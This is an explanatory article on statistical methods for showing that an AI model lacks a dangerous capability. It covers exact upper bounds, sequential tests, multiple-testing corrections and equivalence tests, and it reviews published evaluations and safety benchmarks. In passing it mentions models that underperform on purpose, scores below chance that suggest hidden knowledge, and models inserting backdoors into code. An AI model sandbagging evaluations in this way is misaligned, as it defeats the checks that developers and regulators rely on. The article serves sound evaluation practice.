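# Equivalence testing and Bayesian evidence for the absence of dangerous AI capabilities

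## Why does failing to find a capability not show that it is absent?

In a capability evaluation, evaluators give an AI model tasks and judge from its scores whether it has some ability. When the ability is dangerous, such as writing working attack software or guiding a novice through making a pathogen, developers and regulators usually hope the model lacks it.

A model that fails all 20 of its attempts at a dangerous task may still be able to do it. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), and a model that succeeds one time in a hundred would fail all 20 about 82% of the time. Success rates this low can still matter a good deal because people can retry. Someone who makes 50 attempts with the one-in-ten model has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

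Developers have already had to make decisions based on this kind of evidence. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues more generally that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Release documents also regularly report finding no sign of a capability. For example, the summary of cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the tests were to detect the capability if the model had it.

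### What "not significant" means

Researchers usually judge an experiment with a significance test, which is badly suited to showing that a capability is absent. The test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that it may reject, which is usually that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from what that hypothesis predicts as the one observed. Strictly, every other assumption behind the calculation must also be true, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the result "significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

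A test of this kind can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is a false alarm, in which the researcher rejects a null hypothesis that is true. The 0.05 cut-off limits how often that happens over many uses of the test. A type II error is a miss, in which there is a real effect but the researcher fails to reject the null hypothesis. The cut-off doesn't limit how often misses happen, which depends on the size of the effect and the amount of data. Statisticians measure this with power, the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when the truth differs from it by a stated amount. A test with 80% power to detect an effect of some size will miss an effect of that size one time in five.

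A trial with low power can miss a real effect. Suppose 20 people attempt a laboratory-planning task with an AI model and 20 others attempt it with only the internet. Six people succeed with the model and three without it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, 30% against 15%, but an exact test gives a p-value of 0.45, which is far from statistically significant. If the trial had 200 people in each group and the same success rates, with 60 successes against 30, the p-value would fall below 0.001. The model would be no more helpful than in the small trial, and the p-value would be lower only because there was more data.

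If the model raises the success rate from 15% to 30%, the small trial, with 20 people per group, has only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the effect (its power), so it will come out "not significant" roughly 88% of the time. If the model gives no help at all, the trial will come out "not significant" at least 95% of the time. These probabilities are so close that a non-significant result does little to distinguish a model that doubles people's success rate from one that has no effect.

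In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a classic note on medical trials, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference, since the word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference. One of their examples is a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

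Altman and Bland's other example is a set of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Pooled, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but only five found a significant benefit on their own. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results, which seemed to count against the drugs when read individually, for a long delay before doctors appreciated what streptokinase could do. A series of small AI evaluations could easily obscure a real effect in the same way if each "found no significant uplift" (uplift being how much better people do with the model than with ordinary resources alone). Greenland and colleagues give a simple case in which five studies, each with a non-significant p-value of 0.10, combine to a p-value of 0.01.

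Despite thirty years of warnings, people still take a non-significant result to mean that there is no effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results, and found misunderstandings in every group. In research it describes on Australian students, 39% took a non-significant test result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% when they saw the results as confidence intervals.

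High power does not fully justify the inference either. If a trial has 90% power to detect an effect of a given size, and the observed effect is a little over half that size, the p-value against "no effect" can be about 0.07, which is not significant, while the p-value against the full effect is about 0.15. The observed effect is closer to the full effect than to zero, but a researcher who reports "not significant, with 90% power" will leave most readers believing the opposite.

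The 20 failed attempts are an extreme version of the same problem. If the null hypothesis is a success rate of zero, 20 failures are certain, so the p-value is 1, the highest possible. But the same data don't rule out a true rate of 10% either, which has a p-value of 0.12, well above the cut-off. No number of failures can reject the hypothesis of zero, so when every attempt fails, a test of that hypothesis can only return "no evidence of the capability".

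Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, address this problem by reversing the null hypothesis. They start from the claim that the model's success rate is at or above some safety threshold, and the evaluator can conclude that it is lower only if the data reject that claim. The 5% cut-off then limits the chance of wrongly declaring the model safe. In the ordinary test, it limits false alarms, while the chance of overlooking a dangerous capability depends on the sample size. With a threshold of 10%, the 20 failures are not enough to reject the claim, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts with probability 0.12, which is above 0.05. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings had too little power for the thresholds implied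 by the accompanying policy claims.

### What "absent" can mean

Before anyone can test for absence, they have to say what is supposed to be absent. A statement that a model "lacks" a dangerous capability may stand for any of these:

- The model cannot do the task under any feasible elicitation, where elicitation means the effort made to get a model to show its full ability, by prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training.
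- The model's success rate is below a stated threshold.
- The model gives people no meaningful help beyond what they could get without it.
- The model has lost something it once knew, because its developer removed it.
- The model declines when people ask.

A capability is often absent in one sense but present in another. A model may know a lot of virology and still give no meaningful help, because its users could have found the same facts in a textbook or because they mainly lack laboratory skills. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts stays below a 1% threshold, but it can do the task. A model that has lost its knowledge of a subject may regain it with a little further training.

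People often mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, having a capability, from performance, successfully showing it. Evaluators only observe performance. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) points out that safety fine-tuning (further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests) often works by suppressing capabilities, so a benchmark score can make a suppressed ability look absent. Low and high refusal rates can both mislead evaluators. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, measures knowledge, refusal and harm separately because a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to give them, or may refuse most requests but give usable answers to the few it accepts.

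Anwar and colleagues also complain that researchers argue about whether a model "has" a capability without agreeing on what that means. They distinguish three claims that a rigorous account would need to support: that a capability is completely absent, partially present, or robustly present. Twenty straight failures are quite strong evidence against robust presence, because a model that succeeded nine times in ten on those tasks, prompted in that way, would essentially never fail 20 in a row. But the failures don't show whether the capability is completely absent or partially present, and partial presence of a dangerous capability may be enough for an attacker.

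Anwar and colleagues propose one definition in which a capability always applies to a particular domain. A model has the capability if it behaves like a function that does the task correctly for inputs drawn from a stated set. Sampling from that set is enough to show robust presence over a modest set of inputs. But a claim of complete absence covers every input that anyone might type, and no test set is a sample of all those inputs. They list as an open problem how to prove that a model lacks a capability without testing it on the whole input space.

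### Why one success outweighs many failures

If a model completes a dangerous task once, it can do the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because better prompts, tools or training might have turned it into a success. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this a commonplace of AI evaluation.

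Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error). A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. No statistical analysis of the first results would have revealed that these higher rates were possible, and a thousand more attempts with the original set-up would only have measured the 5% more precisely. *Frontier Lag* (2026) rightly concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the evaluators elicited those capabilities.

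A successful test proves that a capability is present only if the scoring was right and the model had not memorised the answer. Anwar and colleagues also note that elaborate prompting can teach a model something new. For example, a model that can add may learn to multiply from instructions in the prompt, which makes it unclear whether the evaluators revealed an ability or created one. This uncertainty matters less for safety, because the danger is the same either way if an attacker could write the same instructions.

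Kaur (2026) poses a more serious challenge in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arguing that critics have gone too far in treating clean test results as worthless. Kaur takes a benchmark of 520 prompts and compares two possible rates of harmful answers, 1% and 0.5%. A run with no harmful answers would happen about 0.5% of the time at the higher rate and about 7% of the time at the lower rate. A clean run therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14, and by Kaur's measure it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single harmful answer. The factor shrinks towards 1 as harmful answers get rarer, and is only 1.3 when the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%.

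This is correct, but it concerns how often the model gives harmful answers, not whether it can. A single harmful answer in 520 would also favour the lower of Kaur's first two rates, since we would expect about five at 1%, but it would still show that the model can produce such an answer. Kaur agrees with the critics that a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that the model is capable of it under some procedure, while a run with no harmful output is about as probable whether the model is capable or not.

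The opposing positions on whether evaluations can set upper bounds are mostly compatible, because they concern different procedures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi bound the success rate under the procedure that the evaluators used, while Barnett and Thiergart deny that anyone can bound what the model would do under an untried procedure. Both can be right, so a claim of absence needs some way to connect results from the tested procedure to untried ones. Barnett and Thiergart allow that this is possible in principle for misuse by people, because evaluators need only be better than attackers at eliciting the capability. Evaluators might achieve this by using versions of the model that have had no safety training, or by training the model on the dangerous task directly. They lose that advantage if the attackers have the model's weights, and it is little help with a model that underperforms on purpose.

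A defensible claim of absence therefore needs a bound on the success rate or the effect, a margin (the largest rate or difference too small to matter, fixed before anyone sees the data), and an argument that the elicitation was good enough. Several statistical methods can supply the bound and compare it with the margin. An exact upper bound gives the highest success rate still compatible with a run of failures. An equivalence test checks whether the data can reject the hypothesis that a difference is at least as large as the margin. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are if the capability is absent than if it is present to a stated degree. A hierarchical model estimates related tasks together, so results on one inform the estimates for the others.

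The most direct evidence about elicitation is a positive control, in which evaluators run the same test on a model known to have the capability and see how often they find it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the result of this test.

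## What does a run of failed attempts prove about the success rate?

A run of failed attempts can put an upper limit on a model's success rate, and a longer run gives a lower limit, but it can't show that the rate is zero. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the attempts are variations on a few tasks, they aren't independent, and the calculated limit is usually too low.

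Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less than 1% of the time. The test goes like this:

1. The evaluator sets a threshold, p0, of 1%. The null hypothesis is that the true success rate is p0 or higher.
2. The evaluator fixes the number of attempts, n, and the acceptable risk of wrongly declaring the rate to be below the threshold, usually 5%.
3. The model makes the n attempts and the evaluator counts the successes, k.
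4. The evaluator calculates how probable k or fewer successes would be if the true rate were exactly p0. This is the p-value. Rates above p0 need no separate check, because they make so few successes even less probable.
5. If the p-value is 5% or less, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the rate is below p0.

When every attempt fails, the p-value is the probability of n failures in a row at the threshold success rate p0, which is (1 − p0)^n. With a threshold of 1%, the p-value is 0.05004 after 298 failures and 0.0495 after 299, so it takes 299 failures to put the rate below 1% at 95% confidence. A test with fewer attempts can't reach that conclusion even if the model fails every one. A threshold of 10% needs only 29 failures, while 0.1% needs 2,995 and 0.01% needs 29,956.

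### The upper bound and the rule of three

The same equation gives the upper bound on the success rate. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is 13.9% after 20 failures and 0.57% after 520.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The rule is accurate even for fairly short runs, and for 20 failures it gives 15%.

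In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk per operation ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

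The "95%" means that evaluators who use this method will set a bound below the true rate at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that this particular model's rate lies under the bound, which also depends on how plausible each possible rate was before testing.

The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which a contrast agent used in medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, but this is no reason to think that the new agent is worse. An agent exactly as risky as the old one would cause no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the result is little evidence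 that the two agents differ in risk. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance has drug-safety staff use the rule of three to assign frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials, which can likewise make a side effect look more common than it is.

Treating the bound as a cautious estimate can also lead people to underestimate a risk. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If her parents had used the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. The statisticians' own best estimate of the false-positive rate put it at 5.3%. An AI evaluator who uses an upper bound for an automated grader's false-alarm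 rate could likewise dismiss a real alarm.

### When some attempts succeed

After even one success, the evaluator can only claim that the model succeeds rarely. If the model succeeds k times in n attempts, the upper bound is the success rate at which k or fewer successes would have a probability of exactly 5%. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits illustrated in the case of the binomial* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) introduced this method and provided charts for reading off the limits. A spreadsheet can now calculate the bound, which is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

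With one success, the upper bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05. The first term is the probability of no successes and the second is the probability of exactly one. One success in 520 attempts raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%. An evaluator who sees one success needs 473 attempts to put the rate below 1%.

Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound exact because the risk of error never exceeds the stated 5%, whatever the true rate. Some regulators require exact intervals for this reason, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). But the actual risk is often well under 5%, so the intervals are wider than they need to be.

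### How often does a safe model pass?

The 299-attempt test rarely passes a model whose success rate is 1% or more, but it also fails many models whose rates are well below that threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the threshold, has only about a 55% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a success. This probability is the test's power at that rate.

More attempts don't automatically help. If the evaluator runs 400 attempts, one success is still too many, and the same model now has more chances to produce one. It passes only 45% of the time. Power improves once there are enough attempts for the test to tolerate a success or two:

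| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance that a 0.2% model passes | Chance that a 0.5% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% | 46% |

All four tests keep the chance of passing a model with a 1% success rate at or just under 5%. Even the largest test will fail a model whose success rate is half the threshold more than half the time.

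Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in work for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, derive exact tests of this kind and their power curves, which plot the chance of passing against the true success rate. An evaluator who draws the curve beforehand can see whether the planned test has a reasonable chance of supporting the claim. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi judged published negative findings underpowered by this standard.

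### Stopping early and carrying on

The table is only valid if the evaluator chooses a row before testing. If the evaluator starts with 299 attempts but is willing to carry on to 473 after one success, a model with a true rate of 1% has two chances to pass, and the risk of wrongly passing it rises from 5.0% to 7.6%. If the evaluator is also willing to carry on to 628 after a second success, the risk is 9.3%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), on testing robots, also warns against adding trials to a test of fixed size.

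A sequential test lets the evaluator look at the results after every attempt without inflating the error rate. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the standard one, the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator picks two rates to compare, say the 1% threshold and a comfortably safe 0.2%, and tracks how many times more probable the results so far are at 0.2% than at 1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each success multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or one fifth. If the ratio reaches 20, the evaluator stops and concludes that the rate is below 1%. If it falls to one tenth, the evaluator stops without that conclusion.

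Wald showed that if the true rate is 1%, the ratio has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test continues. Checking the ratio repeatedly therefore doesn't raise the chance of error above 5%.

With these settings, a model that never succeeds passes after 373 attempts. Each success raises the number of failures required by about 200. A model with a true rate of 0.2% passes about 94% of the time, and the test takes roughly 550 attempts on average, compared with 773 for the fixed test with similar power. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average when the true rate is one of the two chosen rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average than a fixed test when the capability is absent.

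The main drawback of sequential testing is that nobody knows in advance how long the test will take, which is awkward when human experts have to grade each attempt. This matters less for automated tests. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) argue that AI evaluators should adopt sequential testing generally, because evaluations differ in how much statistical power they need, so a benchmark of fixed size either wastes computation or gives unreliable answers.

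### Testing many capabilities at once

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities before a release. Suppose they test for ten, all exactly at the threshold, and have a 5% chance of wrongly declaring each one absent. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong declaration is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten has to meet a cut-off of 0.5%. The total risk then can't exceed 5%, even if the results are correlated. The correction requires surprisingly few extra attempts here. Each test needs 528 straight failures instead of 299, and with a hundred capabilities it would need 757.

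Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a correction based on a test by the statistician Simes. The evaluator ranks the ten p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. If any p-value is at or below its limit, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that all ten capabilities are at or above the threshold. This test can reject that hypothesis when Bonferroni doesn't, but on its own it shows only that at least one capability is below the threshold, without identifying which. It also isn't valid for every kind of correlation between the tests.

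A developer needs a correction for multiple tests if they will act on each result separately, for example by dropping safeguards for whichever capabilities pass, or if they retest new versions of a model until one passes. A developer who claims only that all ten capabilities are below the threshold doesn't need one. If even one capability were at or above the threshold, its test would pass at most 5% of the time, so the developer would wrongly make the joint claim at most 5% of the time.

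Testing the joint claim has low statistical power. If the tests are independent, a model with a true rate of 0.2% on every task would pass all ten of the 299-attempt tests about once in 400 tries. With 773 attempts per test, it would pass all ten about 48% of the time.

### What is the rate a rate of?

The rates so far have been per attempt, but people who want to misuse a model can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success. The LessWrong essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder* compares this to trying to stop anyone from making meringues without permission. A recipe leaves out details that a cook needs, but that offers little protection when millions of people have cooked before and each can make several attempts.

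The threshold for the success rate per attempt, p, should depend on the number of attempts, N, that a determined user could make. To keep the user's chance of any success below 5%, (1 − p)^N must be above 0.95. For 500 attempts, p must be below about one in 9,750. An evaluator would need about 29,200 failures in a row to show this with 95% confidence.

To show with 95% confidence that a user's chance of succeeding at least once is below 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 times as many failed attempts, with no successes, as the user could make, however many that is. If the evaluator makes only as many attempts as the user could, and all of them fail, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the user's chance of success is below 95%.

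This calculation assumes that the user can recognise a success and easily try again. Both are often true of software attacks, since an exploit either works or doesn't. They are much less true in biology, where finding out that a set of instructions is wrong may take weeks in a laboratory, so N would be far smaller. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some risk metric in a particular deployment setting. One of its example metrics is the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that a model inserts into a company's code per month. To convert a rate per attempt into a monthly count, the evaluator has to know how many opportunities the model gets in a month.

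An evaluator can avoid some of these assumptions by measuring whole campaigns, in which a skilled tester works on the model for as long as an attacker might. Each campaign then counts as one trial, as Kaur points out, even if the tester sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer. Kaur considers counting those prompts as separate trials the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formulas in their own favour. If five such campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the success rate per campaign is 45%, whereas treating them as 500 independent prompts gives an upper bound of 0.6%. The 45% bound is weak, but it applies to the quantity that matters for misuse. Bringing it below 10% would take 29 failed campaigns in total.

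Even simple benchmarks can leave unclear what counts as one attempt. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

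A rate is also an average over the prompts in the test. Suppose a model always succeeds on one kind of prompt, which makes up one in a thousand test prompts, and always fails on the rest. Its average rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who discovers that kind of prompt will succeed every time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that established evaluation methods can't give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks. A bound on the average rate doesn't provide that assurance unless attackers choose their prompts much as the evaluators did.

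### How much could existing test suites show?

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, applied the same formulas to eight public test suites. The audit takes only the number of prompts from each suite and assumes the same harm rates for all of them, so the results concern what a test of a given size could show, not how any model behaved.

The suites are fairly good at detecting common harms. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%, and every suite except XSTest, which has 250, has at least that many. At a true rate of 0.1%, none of the eight suites is large enough. A model with that rate would give no harmful answers 73% of the time on StrongREJECT (313 prompts), 59% of the time on AdvBench (520 prompts), and 12% of the time on the largest suite, a 2,100-question subset of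 SafetyBench.

These figures are correct, since they follow directly from (1 − p)^n, but Kaur overstates the case in saying that current public benchmarks support every claim in the audit when the harm rate is 1%. The most demanding claim, a hundredfold shift in the odds towards safety, takes 915 prompts, and only the SafetyBench subset has that many. The comparison also mixes different kinds of test, as Kaur acknowledges. XSTest, the smallest suite in the audit, uses 250 harmless prompts to measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, the largest, consists of multiple-choice questions. Neither is designed to elicit harmful behaviour, so a perfect result on either would be little evidence about such behaviour, however many prompts it had.

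Developers could publish these bounds with almost no extra work, because calculating them takes only the number of trials and the number of harmful results. In a preliminary review of nine documents that developers had published about their models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact values for both numbers.

Comparing two models takes far more data than bounding the rate of one. An evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%.

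## How does an equivalence test show that a difference is too small to matter?

An upper bound on a success rate is appropriate when a model fails nearly every attempt, but many claims that a capability is absent compare two scores. A developer may claim that a treated model knows no more about a dangerous subject than a reference model, or that people with the model do no better than people without it. Neither score is likely to be near zero, because models guess and people look things up, so the developer has to show that the gap between the scores is small.

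An equivalence test swaps the null and alternative hypotheses, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do for a single model's success rate. The null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the researcher concludes that it is smaller only if the data reject that hypothesis. A study with too little data therefore fails to show equivalence.

### From generic drugs to AI models

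The standard equivalence test comes from drug regulation. A company that sells a generic copy of a drug has to show that the copy delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. Many researchers used to do this with an ordinary significance test. If they found no significant difference, and estimated that the study had at least 80% power to detect a difference that mattered, they called the two products equivalent.

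Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987) that this method can declare two products equivalent on weak evidence but not on stronger evidence. Schuirmann considered a small study in which any difference under 20 units is harmless. Suppose the observed difference is 10 units, with a standard error of 6. (The standard error measures how much the observed difference would vary from study to study.) The difference is not significant, so the old method declares the products equivalent. If a more precise study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the difference is significant and the old method no longer declares equivalence, although the evidence for equivalence is now much better.

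Schuirmann's alternative, two one-sided tests (TOST), reverses both verdicts. The imprecise study now fails, because the true difference could plausibly be as high as 20.9 units, just over the limit. In the precise study it could plausibly be only as high as 13.6 units, so that study passes. The old method also had no fixed error rate. Schuirmann calculated that, for products that differed by exactly the limit, the old method's chance of wrongly declaring equivalence could reach 6% in a small study and 9.6% in a larger one, and would approach 20% as studies grew.

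TOST became the standard method for generic drugs, but psychologists adopted it much later. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gave them a primer and free software. Lakens had found that 108 articles in one psychology journal used the words "no effect", almost always because a result was non-significant. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* links the method's spread to psychology's replication crisis, when researchers who could not reproduce a published effect wanted to show that it was negligible. One such effect was Daryl Bem's apparent finding that people could predict the future.

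### How the two tests work

Let d be the observed difference between the treated model's score and the reference model's, SE the standard error of that difference, and m the margin. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is either −m or lower, or +m or higher. TOST handles the two possibilities separately:

- The lower test rejects "−m or lower" if (d + m) / SE is at least 1.645.
- The upper test rejects "+m or higher" if (d − m) / SE is at most −1.645.

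The researcher declares equivalence only if both tests reject. The value 1.645 cuts off 5% at one end of a normal distribution, and small samples need a slightly larger value. Researchers usually report the larger of the two tests' p-values, because if that one is below 0.05, so is the other.

If each model answers n questions and the two scores are p1 and p2, then SE = √(p1(1 − p1)/n + p2(1 − p2)/n). This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent.

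Rearranging the two conditions shows that both tests reject exactly when d − 1.645 × SE is above −m and d + 1.645 × SE is below +m. These two values are the ends of the 90% confidence interval for the difference, so the researcher can check whether the whole interval lies between −m and +m.

An equivalence test with a 5% error rate uses a 90% interval, which leaves out 5% at each end, because the true difference can't be both above +m and below −m. If it is +m or higher, the researcher can wrongly declare it too small to matter only if the upper test rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) makes the more general argument that the chance of both tests rejecting can't exceed the chance of a given one rejecting. For the same reason, a developer who claims that all ten capabilities are below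 a threshold needs no correction for running multiple tests.

### An example with two sample sizes

Suppose a reference model scores 26% on four-option questions about a dangerous subject, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A treated model scores 27%. The evaluators have set a margin of 5 percentage points.

| | 1,000 questions each | 200 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.0 points | 4.4 points |
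| p-value, ordinary test | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| p-value, lower test | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| p-value, upper test | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 90% confidence interval | −2.2 to +4.2 points | −6.3 to +8.3 points |
| Equivalent within 5 points? | Yes | Not shown |

The ordinary test gives a nonsignificant result in both studies, and its p-value is higher in the smaller one. Only the equivalence test distinguishes a study that rules out a 5-point difference from one that doesn't.

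The smaller study could not have passed. With scores near 26% and 200 questions per model, the 90% interval extends about 7.3 points either side of the observed difference, so it can't fit inside a margin of 5 points even if the two scores are identical. The evaluators could have calculated this before running the test.

### When only one direction matters

To show that a model isn't dangerous, evaluators usually need only one of the two tests. If people with an AI model do worse at a laboratory task than people without it, the model isn't giving them dangerous help, however large the gap. The evaluators can therefore check only that the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin. This is called a non-inferiority test, after medical trials that try to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. In the example above, the larger study passes because its interval ends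 at +4.2 points, and the smaller one fails because its interval ends at +8.3.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests for both equivalence and non-inferiority with a 3-point margin. It compares quantized models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. Two models count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within 3 points of zero. A smaller file is "non-inferior" to the top one if it is less than 3 points worse, even if it might be much better.

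The harmful direction depends on what the evaluators measure. A higher score is worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, but a lower rate is worse when measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests. Sometimes both directions matter. A treated model that scored 10% on four-option questions would pass a one-sided test because its score is well below the reference. But that score is also well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model still recognises the right answers and avoids them.

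### How much data the test needs

For two models with scores near p, the number of questions that each model has to answer is approximately:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.28)² / m²

This formula is adapted from Lakens to use percentages. It assumes a 5% error rate and gives the test 80% power if the two models are in fact equally good. The 1.645 comes from the error rate and the 1.28 from the power.

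With p = 26.5% and a margin of 5 points, each model needs about 1,330 questions. The study with 1,000 questions per model was therefore a little small, and two identical models would have passed its equivalence test only 63% of the time. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, a margin of 2.5 points needs about 5,340 questions, and a margin of 1 point needs more than 33,000. A non-inferiority test needs fewer questions because only one test has to pass. The 1.28 in the formula becomes 0.84, which lowers the requirement for a 5-point margin to about 960 questions.

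These figures are best cases because they assume no true difference. If the treated model is 1 point better than the reference, the true difference is only 4 points from the upper limit, and the two-sided test needs almost 1,600 questions instead of 1,330. The number of questions needed keeps growing as the true difference approaches the margin.

Evaluators can often use fewer questions by giving both models the same ones and comparing the answers question by question. The standard error then depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured this disagreement in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found a median of 12% of questions. From this, Singh calculates that showing equivalence typically takes 825 questions for a 3-point margin, 1,855 for 2 points and 7,420 for 1 point. Treating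 the two models' answers as independent would raise the 2-point figure to 7,722.

These numbers are too low to give the 80% power that Singh states. The calculation uses 0.84, the value for a single one-sided test, but TOST requires passing two. With Singh's numbers, two equally good models would pass both about 60% of the time. For 80% power, the three figures should be about 1,140, 2,570 and 10,280. Singh's figures are correct for a non-inferiority test.

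The saving from pairing also depends on how often the models agree. Compressed models mostly give the same answers as their originals. But if two models guess independently and score 26% and 27%, one will be right and the other wrong on about 39% of questions, and the paired calculation will need as many questions as the unpaired one. Evaluators who expect a treated model to guess therefore can't count on pairing to reduce the number of questions much.

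### Where should the margin come from?

No formula gives the equivalence margin. Schuirmann left the choice to experts in medicine and drug science, and said the statistician should not make it.

The best way to choose the margin is to consider what would happen if the true difference were just under it, since a pass doesn't rule that out. Five extra correct answers per hundred on a multiple-choice test might not matter. But suppose 2% of people can complete some dangerous task without AI help. With a margin of 5 points, a model that raised the figure to nearly 7% could still pass, even though it more than tripled the number of people who succeed. When the starting rate is low, evaluators would do better to set the margin as a proportion of that rate, which Schuirmann's method also allows.

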